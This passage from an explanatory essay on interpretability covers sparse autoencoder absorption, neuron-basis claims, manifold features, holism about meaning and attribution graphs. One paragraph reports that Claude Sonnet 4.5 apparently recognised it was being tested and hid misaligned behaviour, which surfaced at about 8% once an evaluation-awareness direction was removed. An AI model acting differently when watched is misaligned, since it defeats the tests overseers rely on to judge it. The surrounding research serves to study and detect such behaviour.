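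*Absorption* causes more trouble for labels. Suppose that one latent fires on words that start with L and another fires on the word "lion". The first latent ought to fire on "lion" as well, but training can make "lion" an exception. The reason is the sparsity penalty. Let f₁ be the model's direction for "starts with L" and f₂ its direction for "lion", each of length one and at right angles to the other. Ignoring everything else about the two words, the activation for "lemon" is f₁ and the activation for "lion" is f₁ + f₂. Two dictionaries can rebuild both words exactly:

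| | Columns of the dictionary | Code for "lemon" | Code for "lion" | Penalty on "lion" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without absorption | f₁ and f₂ | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | 2λ |
| With absorption | f₁ and (f₁ + f₂)/√2 | (1, 0) | (0, √2) | about 1.41λ |

An encoder with the rows f₁ − f₂ and √2 f₂ produces the codes in the second line. Because the reconstructions are equally good and the penalty is lower, training pushes toward the dictionary in which the "starts with L" latent fires on "lemon" but not on "lion". *A is for Absorption* (2024) proves a more general result with a parameter δ that runs from 0 (no absorption) to 1 (full absorption). The reconstruction is perfect at every value of δ, and the penalty falls steadily as δ rises, as long as the specific feature sometimes occurs.

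In this example, the model and its activations are the same in both lines of the table. The exception for "lion" comes entirely from the penalty that researchers added to make the codes sparse, so it is hard to regard such a latent as one of the model's own units. Someone who saw that the latent was off for "lion" would be wrong to conclude that the model had not represented the word's first letter. The latent's label would not reveal the exception, because it would be based only on excerpts containing words on which the latent fires.

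Better training objectives may remove some of these faults. Matryoshka autoencoders, for example, train nested dictionaries together, so that a small group of latents has to rebuild the activation without help from the rest. A general latent in that group has less to gain from leaving exceptions to more specific latents outside it. Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, mention this objective as a response to absorption, but their own results show how deeply design choices affect a dictionary. Suppose that two latents are active at strengths z₁ and z₂ and that their directions have an inner product of ρ. If the encoder uses the same directions as the decoder and has no offset, it reads the first strength as

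z₁ + ρz₂

This is correct only if ρ is zero, so training pushes directions that are often active together towards a right angle. An encoder with an offset, or with directions of its own, can compensate for the extra ρz₂ without removing the overlap. Costa and Tolooshams found these differences in autoencoders trained on Pythia 160M. The angle between two latents therefore depends partly on the autoencoder's design, so it is an imperfect measure of how closely the model relates two concepts.

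Their analysis also matters for unfamiliar inputs. The encoder applies one formula, learned from the training sample, to every activation instead of searching for the best code for each. They note that the resulting loss in accuracy can be small for data like those used in training, but this doesn't establish that it is small for other kinds of text.

### Untrained models and random baselines

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that when researchers train autoencoders on both kinds of transformer, automated measures of interpretability fail to separate the two. A transformer with random weights has learned nothing about language, so its label scores should be much lower if high scores came from concepts a model had learned.

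Even an untrained transformer looks up a different vector for each token and processes the same text in the same way every time. The word "bridge" therefore produces a recognisable pattern in the residual stream, and an autoencoder could learn a latent for it. That latent would track a regularity in the text, so the label "the word 'bridge'" would be accurate and score well even though the network has no concept of a bridge.

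So a good label score shows that a latent tracks something about the input, but that something may be much simpler than a concept the model uses. The result doesn't account for every success, because nothing in an untrained network would make a photograph of the Golden Gate Bridge and the bridge's name in Korean activate the same latent. Transfer between very different inputs is therefore stronger evidence of such a concept than a high average score on one corpus.

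*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examines whether sparse autoencoders beat random baselines. If a partly random dictionary scored as well as a trained one on some measure, a high score on that measure couldn't show that training had found the model's features. Cunningham and colleagues compared their latents with random directions from a trained model, so their comparison can't show how much of the score depends on what the model has learned.

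### Structure in the reconstruction error

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, found that much of what a dictionary fails to rebuild in an activation isn't random noise, which makes the failure matter more. A linear function of the original activation could predict about half of the error vector and more than 90% of its norm (its length). They also found that larger autoencoders mostly rebuild poorly the same contexts that smaller ones do, so researchers shouldn't assume that a bigger dictionary will fix the inputs that a smaller one described worst.

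The predictable half of the error could come from features missing from the dictionary, which would leave a linear trace. Someone who believes in a finite stock of features can say that a larger dictionary would eventually include them. But the predictable half could also come from the penalty. In the three-direction example, the penalty changed the code from 2 to 1.95, which leaves an error of 0.05 times d₁. That error is exactly proportional to the activation, so it is perfectly predictable even though no feature is missing.

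The other half, the "nonlinear" error, challenges the basic formula more. Engels and colleagues suggest that it may be fundamentally different from the rest of the error. If it came mainly from poor codes, searching more carefully for each activation's code should remove much of it, but their search reduced it only very slightly. Predicting it from the autoencoder outputs of earlier layers reduced it more. What remains might consist of features that aren't directions, or of something the autoencoder itself introduces, and these two possibilities would have very different implications for what the model represents.

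Computing the error on a new input requires no labels, so an unusually large error is a useful warning that the dictionary describes that input badly. A small error is weaker evidence that the description is good because, as the "lion" example shows, a dictionary can rebuild an activation perfectly even when its labels are misleading.

### The claim that neurons are already legible

If dictionaries are only a fitted description, the model's own units might be the neurons in its MLP layers, which researchers had already dismissed. Nick Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in October 2026 that they are. Neurons are better candidates for natural units than the coordinates of the residual stream, because the model applies a nonlinear function to each neuron separately, so rotating them would change its behaviour. Each neuron also has a direction in the stream. Shone and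 Dunlap (2026) explain in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that a neuron adds to the stream its activation multiplied by one fixed vector. The model's weights determine this vector, so no second network is needed to find it.

Researchers had moved from neurons to dictionaries because single neurons seemed *polysemantic*, responding to several unrelated things. The standard explanation was superposition. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata now thinks that he and others misread the evidence. A famous neuron in the image model InceptionV1 responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and he proposes that it detects a V shape they share. He and Olah had also found a circuit in which information about cars seemed to spread into dog neurons for storage, but he now says that no later neuron reads the combination back out. Almost none of the neurons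 in InceptionV1's last layer were interpretable, but after changes to the architecture that kept the size and training data the same, he counts 99 to 100% of them as easy to interpret.

He mostly attributes the rest to *recursive generalisation*, in which a neuron that responds to one thing comes to respond to related things during training. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". A list of the texts that activate this neuron might look arbitrary to someone who didn't know its history.

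For language models, Cammarata relies on preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model. Its neurons can take strong positive or strong negative values, so the audits count each neuron's two "poles" separately. The resulting estimates are that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood. Cammarata calls the essay informal and its thesis a working hypothesis. He says the 90% figure depends on how many weak activations an auditor counts and on what the auditor accepts as one thing. For instance, a neuron for Donald Trump also responds, more weakly, to MAGA hats and people connected with him.

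The weak point of such an audit is judging what counts as one thing. An ingenious person can find a common theme in almost any collection, and Cammarata thought of "V shape" only after looking at the same images hundreds of times. Other cases are more convincing because a check could have shown the proposed theme to be wrong. One neuron fired on "pr", on strings of encoded characters in web addresses and on some Bengali text. When Cammarata decoded the addresses and translated the Bengali, he found "pr" words there too.

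In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Goodfire's companion paper of 10 November, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) replaced much of this judgement with measurements on another model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. When they removed the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations each time the model ran, its prediction loss rose by only 2.9%. They also traced which earlier neurons drive each neuron and which later ones use its output, and grouped these patterns into "modes". Most neurons had a single mode or one that mattered far more than the rest.

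Tigges and colleagues had AI agents experiment on neurons and write descriptions of them. A judge model given only a description could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. When the researchers replaced a neuron's strong activations with values simulated from its description, they undid 73% of the recoverable damage caused by removing the neuron. The descriptions also let the agents write passages that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

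That last result is the most relevant to new inputs, because the agents wrote the passages themselves instead of selecting them from the corpus. It shows that a description can be used to write new text that activates the neuron, though not that the description would identify all such text. The 95% figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because passages about Colorado are much easier to tell from random passages than from passages about Utah. The paper describes a Colorado neuron with a rare second mode for tornadoes, and acknowledges that some neurons are polysemantic. A label based on the usual mode would fail on text that triggers the second one, which is rare in the sample.

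Support has also come from outside Goodfire. At Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap used neurons to detect harmful text in open models. The neurons generally did better than keyword or similarity search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They worked about as well as trained methods when used as steering directions. In a companion post, Shone and Dunlap report that neurons rarely add two unrelated concepts to the residual stream at once. This weakens the old objection that a neuron can have more than one meaning, because that causes little confusion if the context settles which meaning applies.

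Reactions to Cammarata's essay were divided. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, calls it good work that people have oversold. Cammarata had started an earlier project at OpenAI that rated only 1.7% of neurons in a language model as interpretable, and Mowshowitz warns that this figure and the new 90% are not directly comparable. He also quotes an observer who noticed that the most excited responses came from people outside interpretability, while researchers in the field, including Leo Gao, thought the essay was merely fine. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown*, a hopeful commentary, allows that Cammarata may be wrong, or may be right about the finding but wrong about what it means.

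*Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) raises a more specific doubt. The post welcomes the two Goodfire papers but points out that nobody outside the large laboratories knows whether the results carry over to those laboratories' unpublished architectures. It also notes that researchers took up mechanistic interpretability partly to anticipate what models would do in unexpected situations, and argues that the choice of prompts affects how interpretable a model seems. The same limitation applies to dictionaries. The model's weights fix a neuron's direction, but the neuron's description still comes from the texts on which someone examined it.

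Goodfire also has a commercial interest in the answer. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that OpenAI held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, and that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, took a particular interest in Cammarata's work. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including Goodfire. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Goodfire will use its own platform to analyse the internals of OpenAI's models. This doesn't show that the findings are wrong, and other researchers can repeat the main tests on open models. Until they do, the exact percentages deserve more caution than the general finding that neurons are easier to interpret than people had thought.

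Even if that finding holds, neurons may not replace features of the residual stream. Neurons account for what the MLPs add to a token's vector, but not for its initial embedding or what the attention heads add. Many neurons may also contribute to one representation, so someone who knows what each neuron does could still lack a description of the whole representation.

### Two laboratories change their priorities

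While this dispute continued, two of the groups that had put the most effort into dictionaries turned to other work. On 1 December 2025, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that complete reverse-engineering was no longer its main goal. The team would work directly on AI safety problems and measure progress with *proxy tasks*, objective tests chosen because success on them would be evidence of progress on the real goal.

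Autoencoders are one of the team's main examples of how research had gone wrong. In 2024 the team judged them largely by how well they rebuilt activations at a given level of sparsity. It found some designs that did better, but it couldn't say what a lower error meant unless the error was zero, or how much error was acceptable. The team learned more from practical tests. For example, it predicted that probes built on latents would generalise better to out-of-distribution data, but they mostly didn't. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* still says that autoencoders are useful for discovery, and that more ambitious goals might still succeed with time and investment.

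Anthropic's team announced a similar change a year later. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team had long aimed to break models into interpretable components and describe how those components interact. It now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, along with research on model cognition at other levels of abstraction. Lindsey's reasons are mostly about urgency. Newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so reading their output reveals less, and several recent incidents of unwanted behaviour have needed investigation.

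Those reasons would be just as strong if every latent in Sonnet's dictionary matched a real unit of the model. A team might abandon a correct theory because applying it takes too long, or keep using a tool even though the theory behind it is wrong. The DeepMind team's favourite example of useful work involves Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic's tests had found no misaligned behaviour in the model, apparently because it detected that it was being tested. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with awareness of being evaluated, misaligned behaviour appeared at a rate of about 8%. The direction only had to change the model's behaviour in the right way, so it could have been one of the model's basic units, a mixture of several, or a convenient summary of many neurons.

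DeepMind's team expected probes on latents to generalise well because it thought an interpretable classifier would be more robust, but they did not. One might expect the same if latents were the units the model itself computes with, so the result is some evidence against that view. The team's decision to work on something else, which these tests informed, adds nothing to that evidence because it also reflects deadlines, staff and a judgement about which problems matter most.

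## The view that meaning lies in relations among representations

The researchers in this dispute, whether they favour latents or neurons, are looking for parts that each mean something individually. Grindrod doubts that meaning comes in such parts. He defends the relational view, which holds that the label on a single direction is at best shorthand for how that direction relates to the model's other representations. He asks which theory of meaning the workings of these models suggest, and doesn't argue that the theory must be true of human language.

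### From similarity to holism

The argument starts with word embeddings. A model such as Word2vec learns a vector for each word by predicting missing words from the text around them, and words with similar meanings, such as "king", "queen" and "prince", end up close together. The space captures which words are near which, but its individual coordinates can't be interpreted. Grindrod thinks that transformers also arrange their vectors by similarity of meaning, even though a word's vector changes with its context. He takes this to suggest *holism*, the thesis that expressions get their meaning partly from their relations to one another.

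The philosophers Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected that holism needs a standard of similarity, and that a vector space supplies one only after someone has chosen the space. Two words could be close in one space and far apart in another. Grindrod answers that, in practice, researchers treat two spaces as equivalent for a word if it has the same nearest neighbours in both. This comparison ignores the coordinates and keeps only a network whose nodes are words and whose links are stronger between words that are closer in meaning. Two models with different numbers of dimensions could share such a network. Rotating a model's residual stream would also preserve the network, because rotation changes the coordinates but not the distances between points.

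### Whether latents compose the meaning of a word

Latents suggest a rival view, *decomposition*, on which a word's meaning is made up of more basic meanings. "King" might combine features for masculine, royal and leader. In "Edith got a toy lion for her birthday", the model might take the vector for "lion", remove ferocious and dangerous, and add cuddly and soft. Fodor and Jerrold Katz proposed a theory of this kind in 1963. Fodor later rejected it, partly because philosophers had found few convincing definitions beyond those of "bachelor" and "vixen".

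An autoencoder rebuilds an activation by adding up latents. Grindrod argues that this shows the latents are parts of a vector, but not that they are parts of a meaning. Grindrod's analogy is to suppose that someone prints every English word on its own sheet of paper and cuts each sheet into ten equal columns. Many of the strips will be identical, so the same strip will help to rebuild many different words. Those words share a strip because of the font and layout, whatever they mean.

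The analogy blocks an inference, but it doesn't show that latents are like strips of paper. Nobody could label a strip, whereas many latents fire on a recognisable subject. Grindrod accepts that this counts in favour of decomposition, so he looks at the latents for a particular word. Early in *Moby-Dick*, the narrator speaks of "growing grim about the mouth". In a dictionary of 4,096 latents for a model with a single layer, only four were noticeably active on "growing":

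| Label written by a person | Activation, as a percentage of the latent's maximum |
|---|---|
| "grow" / "grown" | 45.44 |
| Words predicting "me", "myself" or "I" (marked as uncertain) | 15.02 |
| Word endings with "-ing" | 12.43 |
| Physical or body-related verbs | 8.29 |

Each percentage compares a latent's activation with its own maximum, so the four figures are not shares of a total and don't measure how much of the meaning each latent supplies.

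Grindrod chose this example because so few latents were active, which makes it the most favorable case for decomposition. Together the four describe the word's role quite well, as a form of "grow" that ends in "-ing", occurs in a first-person passage, and applies to a part of the body. (The automatic label for the last latent mentions force and effort, which doesn't fit, but the latent's strongest examples are phrases like "his knees flexed".) But they hardly compose the meaning of "growing". The first latent already stands for "grow", so it supplies nearly all of the meaning without breaking it down, and the others add grammar and context.

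One word in a tiny model is weak evidence, so Grindrod also sampled latents at random from dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. The latents' labels included references to salt, air conditioning systems and aviation regulations, which are too specific to be the basic parts of other meanings. A Matryoshka dictionary had some more general latents, such as one for forms of the verb "to be", but still no clear set of basic meanings.

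This evidence weakens decomposition as a theory of word meaning more than it weakens Olah's recombination argument. A latent that fires on every form of "grow" doesn't define "grow", but a model could still reuse it in new sentences. Olah's argument requires units that recur across inputs, but they don't have to be simpler than words.

### The residuum of "red"

Fodor also objected to decomposition on the basis of what he called the *residuum problem*. If a meaning consists of several parts, then removing one of them should leave another possible meaning. Everything red is coloured, so "colour" looks like part of the meaning of "red". The red residuum is whatever distinguishes red from the other colours. It seems that nothing could have the residuum without being coloured, because anything that has it is red. But then the residuum is enough to pick out red by itself, and the "colour" part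 is redundant.

Grindrod thinks latents make this problem worse because they also vary in strength. It is unclear what "king" would mean if the "royal" feature were half as strong. He leaves the problem open.

A defender of decomposition can reply that subtracting "colour" from "red" always yields a vector, even if no text would ever produce it and it matches no possible meaning. But if this residuum never occurs without colour, we can't label it from excerpts, because none would show what it means separately. The sparsity penalty would also favour a single latent for the two together, as it does for "lion". An autoencoder would therefore probably fail to separate colour from the residuum, even if the model had built "red" out of both.

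Another answer is to treat red as a position within colour. Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, define a feature as a *metric space*, meaning a set of values with a distance between any two of them. In the basic formula for an activation, each feature has one fixed direction. In theirs, the direction varies with the feature's value:

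x = ρ₁v₁ + ρ₂v₂ + …

Here ρ is how strongly a feature is present, and v is a vector of length one that gives its value. For the feature "colour", ρ would indicate how much the text is about a colour, and v would indicate which colour. Setting ρ to zero removes the colour completely, so nothing is left to explain.

### Concepts that lie on curves

The best-known example of such a feature is the circle of weekdays. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) found it by grouping latents with similar directions and rebuilding activations from one group at a time. In GPT-2, the groups for weekdays, for months and for years of the twentieth century each formed a circle, in the right order. The paper calls a feature *irreducible* if no rotation or shift of the space splits it into parts that vary independently or that never occur together.

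An autoencoder would represent a circle with separate latents for different points because this lowers its sparsity penalty. If the seven days are spaced evenly around a circle with Monday at (1, 0), Tuesday is at about (0.62, 0.78). Two latents along the axes could reconstruct Tuesday with a penalty of about 1.4λ, but one latent pointing straight at Tuesday has a penalty of only λ, so training favours a separate latent for each day. These seven latents identify the days, but their order is given only by the angles between them. Monday's cosine similarity is 0.62 with Tuesday, −0.22 with Wednesday and −0.90 with Thursday. In this respect the circle supports the relational view, because someone who knew only which latent had fired would miss the order of the days, which the model also represents.

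Real dictionaries are less tidy than this. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) distinguish two ways that latents can cover a curve or surface, which they call a *manifold*. A small group of latents can span all of it, or many latents can each cover one region. They found a mixture of the two, with some regions split too finely and others covered by several redundant latents. This may explain part of the disagreement between seeds, since two runs could divide the same curve differently. Bhalla and colleagues recover the manifolds by searching for latents that tend to fire together or exclude one another, though they consider this unreliable when latents respond to a mixture of things.

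In one case, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) worked out both descriptions in detail, in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*. To predict line breaks in text with a fixed line width, Claude 3.5 Haiku has to track how many characters the current line contains. The researchers found ten latents that respond to overlapping ranges of this count, such as 35 to 55 and 45 to 65. They also averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150. The averages lie on a twisting curve, and six dimensions capture 95% of their variance. Two or three of the latents are active at a time, and their relative strengths locate a count on the curve. When the researchers moved an activation to another count's position within those six dimensions, Haiku's prediction of a line break changed.

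Gurnee and colleagues regard the latents and the curve as two descriptions of one representation. They say the dictionary imposes a "complexity tax" by breaking a simple object into many pieces. But the latents helped them find the curve, and they warn that describing a curve directly takes a lot of work and may not be feasible for concepts less well understood than a count.

Modell and colleagues met a similar difficulty. In GPT-2 small, the years of the twentieth century lie along a curve in almost perfect order, but the distances between them don't match the number of years. They match much better on the scale log(2019 − year), where 2019 is the year GPT-2 was released. On that scale, the gap between 1998 and 1999 is nearly six times the gap between 1900 and 1901. The researchers tried this scale after the obvious one failed, and they acknowledge that their method needs a reasonable first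 guess, which would be hard to make for emotions, for example.

### Whether the points in between mean anything

Grindrod rejects latents as basic parts of meaning but adds them to his network as nodes alongside words. This raises a problem of countability, because there is always a third direction between any two. If every direction were a feature, there would be infinitely many, and he finds it hard to see how a network could contain them all. He answers that most directions in between probably mean nothing. Nobody expects to find a meaning halfway between salt and air conditioning, or between Helen Keller and Jane Goodall, whose latents lie close together in Claude 3 Sonnet's dictionary. His holism therefore requires features to be mostly discrete, although he allows for exceptions such as "tall", whose threshold seems to vary continuously with context.

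The weekday circle can be used to test this. Engels and colleagues found that "very early on Monday" lies slightly towards Sunday in Mistral 7B and "very late on Monday" slightly towards Tuesday, as if the points between days stood for times. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, found similar shifts in Llama 3.1 8B. But clock times caused shifts of at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts similar in size to those from clock times. Moving an activation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, while an equally large move in a direction outside the circle's plane changed it by one to two hours.

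When prompts expressed uncertainty between two days, as in "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", the activations mostly stayed on the line from the centre to one of the days, so they didn't fill the gaps between days either. They moved towards the centre as the prompt became less certain.

*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) supports the continuous reading, because it reports that distances along such curves match distances between the model's output distributions. Gupta and colleagues saw the output change smoothly only when they steered in a late layer. When they steered in an early layer, the output changed in steps, moving little near each day and rapidly between days.

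Grindrod's intuition, then, seems right for weekdays. But weekdays are already discrete, and Gupta and colleagues leave continuous concepts such as colour to future work. Haiku's character counts are evidence against the intuition, since positions between the peaks of two latents represent definite counts. Continuous features needn't refute holism, though. A metric space assigns a distance to every pair of values, however many there are, so it can serve the same purpose as Grindrod's network without requiring features to be countable.

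A more serious worry is that a model might represent these relations without computing with them. Llama 3.1 8B arranges the months in a circle, but Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found that it works out the month six months after August by adding 6 and 8 to get 14 and then converting 14 to February, rather than by moving halfway round the circle. When they copied the relevant part of the model's activation from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". The same 28 neurons in one layer help to compute such sums for months, weekdays, hours and plain numbers.

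Engels and colleagues had shown, in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, that changing the starting day's position on the circle changes the answer. The two findings are compatible if the model takes the starting day from the circle and then uses ordinary addition to get the answer. Addition that the model reuses for several subjects is closer to what the recombination view would predict.

### Relations that similarity leaves out

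The links in Grindrod's network record only how similar two words are. "Happy" and "sad" occur in much the same contexts, so a network based on similarity may place them as close together as "happy" and "joyful". A link without a direction also cannot show that a dog is a kind of animal and not the reverse.

Diera and Scherp (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, tested whether three models represent these differences. They took word pairs from WordNet, a database of English words, with 1,000 pairs for each of four relations: synonyms, antonyms, hypernyms (from "dog" to "animal") and hyponyms (from "dog" to "beagle"). They added 1,000 unrelated pairs and put each pair into neutral sentences such as "A and B are connected". Cosine similarity barely separated synonyms from antonyms in Llama 3.1 8B, the largest of the three models. Linear probes did much better, even though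 the test words had not appeared in their training data. The probes identified 98% of antonyms, 84% of hyponyms, 75% of hypernyms and 74% of synonyms in Llama's best layer for each relation.

For each relation, Diera and Scherp then chose the 256 latents, out of 32,768, that mattered most to a probe. Adding these latents to unrelated pairs raised the share that the probe assigned to the relation by 66 to 79 percentage points. Removing them from related pairs changed the probe's answer from correct to incorrect in 24% of cases for synonyms and 62% for antonyms. Random sets of latents had less than a tenth of the effect. The effects were weak or unstable in the two smaller models, Pythia-70M and GPT-2. Because Diera and Scherp used the probe both to choose the latents and to measure their effects, the results show where the information is but not whether Llama uses it.

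The probes were also sensitive to order and wording. When Diera and Scherp swapped the two words and changed the correct answer to match, accuracy in Llama fell from 89% to 65% for hyponyms but only from 88% to 81% for hypernyms. With the unseen sentence "A occurs with B", average accuracy across layers fell from 72% to 47%, and with the bare pair of words it fell to 55%. The best layers still reached 92% and 74%, respectively, but choosing a layer by its test score overstates a probe's accuracy.

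These results count against a holism that relies only on overall similarity. A holist could add different kinds of links between representations, including directional ones. However, the latents in this study respond to a relation between two words in the same sentence, which doesn't show that "happy" gets its meaning from its opposition to "sad".

### What each picture predicts for a new input

Defenders of decomposition have two replies to Grindrod. The first, which he mentions himself, is that composition can come in degrees. In older theories, a basic meaning either was or wasn't part of a word's meaning, but in a vector space a feature can contribute a little or a lot. The failure to find neat definitions is therefore weaker evidence against decomposition than it once seemed.

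The second reply is that shared features may themselves fix the relations between words. Suppose that "royal", "male" and "female" are perpendicular directions of length one, and that

king = royal + male, queen = royal + female, man = male

The inner product is then 1 for "king" and "queen", 1 for "king" and "man", and 0 for "queen" and "man", which is the number of features each pair shares. If words are built this way, similar words will lie close together, so Grindrod's starting observation doesn't favour holism over decomposition. It is harder to infer features from similarities, because inner products determine a set of vectors only up to rotation and reflection and don't single out any directions as features. Someone who believes in basic features therefore needs other evidence for them, such as evidence that later layers read those directions separately.

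The views differ more clearly on new inputs. Suppose a prompt describes a shade of paint as bluer than teal but greener than navy, and the relevant training text never mentions that shade. Decomposition predicts that familiar latents, perhaps for blue, green and darkness, will fire in a new mixture, and that their existing labels will describe the shade. Holism predicts that the activation will land near those for similar shades, and that the model will treat the new shade much like them, even if no latent matches it. The geometric version predicts more specifically that the shade will have its own position on a surface of colours, and that moving the activation along this surface will change the model's answers gradually. The weekday results show that such a surface can look continuous when the model's behaviour is not.

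Decomposition would be undermined if every active latent matched its label but the labels together gave the wrong shade. Holism would be undermined if the model treated two inputs with the same neighbours very differently, as it presumably must with some antonyms. Holism also explains little about an input that is far from everything familiar, because distant neighbours hardly describe it. Decomposition could still describe such an input if its parts were familiar.

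## Whether later layers use the features

Decomposition and holism are both claims about what an activation represents. Whether later layers use that information is a separate question, as Llama's circle of months showed. Researchers test this by changing a latent and measuring what else changes. Cunningham and colleagues edited latents one at a time and observed how the output changed. Newer methods map how hundreds of latents affect one another on a single prompt.

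### Circuits made of latents

A *circuit* is a small part of a network that accounts for a particular behaviour. Early circuits were made of attention heads or neurons. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) considered these units too hard to interpret, so in *Sparse Feature Circuits* they built circuits from autoencoder latents instead.

To change a latent inside a running model, researchers have to splice the autoencoder into it. Reconstructions alone would make the model worse, as they did in GPT-4, so Marks and colleagues kept the reconstruction error ε as an extra term:

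x = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ + ε

The sum equals the original activation, so the spliced model gives exactly the original output. In the earlier example with three directions, the activation becomes 1.95d₁ + 0.05d₁, where the second term is the error. A researcher who sets the latent to zero removes only 1.95d₁, so any change in the output comes from removing the latent's contribution and not from the autoencoder's inaccuracy.

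The error terms are part of the circuit too. If removing them harms the behaviour, the labelled latents don't account for all of it. This can easily happen, because much of the error has structure.

Running the model once for every latent would take too long, so researchers usually estimate the effects. They multiply the change in a latent by the slope of the output with respect to that latent, and they can compute the slopes for all latents at once. If a latent drops from 3 to 0 and the slope is 0.4, the estimated effect is −1.2. The estimate is accurate only if the slope stays about the same between the two values. A more careful version averages the slope over several points between them.

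Marks and colleagues also used their circuits to improve a classifier on data unlike its training data. The classifier guessed people's professions from short biographies, and it had learned to rely on gender because gender and profession always went together in its training set. A person looked through the latents in its circuit and removed those that had nothing to do with profession. The classifier then did better on biographies in which gender no longer predicted profession. This is a real success for labels on new data, since the person needed no examples of it. But the researchers had created the problem themselves and knew roughly what to look for, and an unplanned failure would be harder to spot in a list of latents.

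### Transcoders and attribution graphs

When one latent influences another several layers later, some of that influence passes through the MLPs in between. Because an MLP is nonlinear, the size of the effect depends on everything else that is active. Researchers can avoid this problem by replacing the MLP with a *transcoder*, which is trained to reproduce the MLP's output from the same input using a few active latents. They can then trace influence through those latents.

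Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, trained *cross-layer* transcoders, in which each latent reads from the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the imitated output of the MLP at that layer and every later one. If a(1), a(2) and so on are the latent activations at each layer, the imitated output at layer ℓ is

ŷ(ℓ) = W(1→ℓ)a(1) + W(2→ℓ)a(2) + … + W(ℓ→ℓ)a(ℓ)

Replacing all of a model's MLPs with transcoders produces a *replacement model*. For a small model with 18 layers, the best replacement model predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues had excluded easy prompts, on which the original was at least 80% confident. Still, a model that differs from the original on half of the remaining prompts is a poor guide to it. Small errors build up from layer to layer, so later transcoders receive inputs unlike those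 they were trained on.

To explain one particular prompt, the team therefore builds a *local* replacement model. They add the errors back, much as Marks and colleagues did, and hold the attention patterns and normalisation factors at the values they had on that prompt. The local model then matches the original exactly. The error terms would produce this match for any transcoder, however bad, so it is not evidence that the latents are right. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local model to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a curve at one point but can diverge from it elsewhere.

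With everything else held fixed, the latents affect one another linearly, and an *attribution graph* shows these effects as edges. The edge from a source latent s to a target latent t is

A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)

where a(s) is the source's activation and w(s→t) is its direct linear effect on the target's input. The weight w adds up every path from source to target that runs through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads without passing through another latent. If one source has an activation of 4 and a weight of 0.5, its edge is 2. If another has an activation of 3 and a weight of −0.2, its edge is −0.6. If nothing else feeds the target, its total input is 1.4, and it fires if that is above its threshold.

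Both factors can change with the prompt. The activation does, and the weight between latents on different tokens depends on the prompt's attention patterns, so an edge applies to only one input. Researchers can also study the transcoder's weights without any prompt, but these are often harder to interpret, because many latents that never fire together have meaningless weights between them.

Even a short prompt can give an attribution graph with millions of edges. Pruning typically removes nine tenths of the nodes while losing about 20% of the behaviour explained, and people then group similar latents by hand. Even before pruning, the graph can't show where the content of the error terms came from, because they have no incoming edges. It also doesn't explain the attention patterns. In a note that Anthropic published in July 2025, Olah describes an attention head as selecting which earlier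 tokens to draw on and carrying features over from them, sometimes in altered form, so that a feature for X becomes one for "the previous token was X" or "say X". Attribution graphs cover the features a head carries over, but not why it selected those tokens.

An example from Ameisen and colleagues shows both the strength and the gap. Given "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", the 18-layer model completed the acronym with "DAG". In the graph, latents for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each lead to latents that promote the word's first letter in the right position, and these lead to latents that promote "DAG". The organisation is invented, so the model can't have memorised its acronym, and latents for a first letter in a given position could be reused for many other names. The word "National" has almost no influence in the graph. The team suspects that it mainly affects where the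 attention heads attend.

### A capital and a sum

Lindsey and colleagues applied these methods to Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Haiku answers "Austin". It could have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin or worked out the state first, and the graph contains both routes. Latents for Dallas lead to latents for Texas, which combine with latents for capitals to promote "Austin". A direct edge also connects Dallas to the latents that promote "Austin".

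To test whether the Texas latents affected the answer, the researchers suppressed them while running the Dallas prompt and, in their place, activated the California latents from a similar prompt about Oakland. Haiku answered "Sacramento". Latents for Georgia produced "Atlanta", and latents for the Byzantine Empire produced "Constantinople", although some of the swaps needed unusually strong activations.

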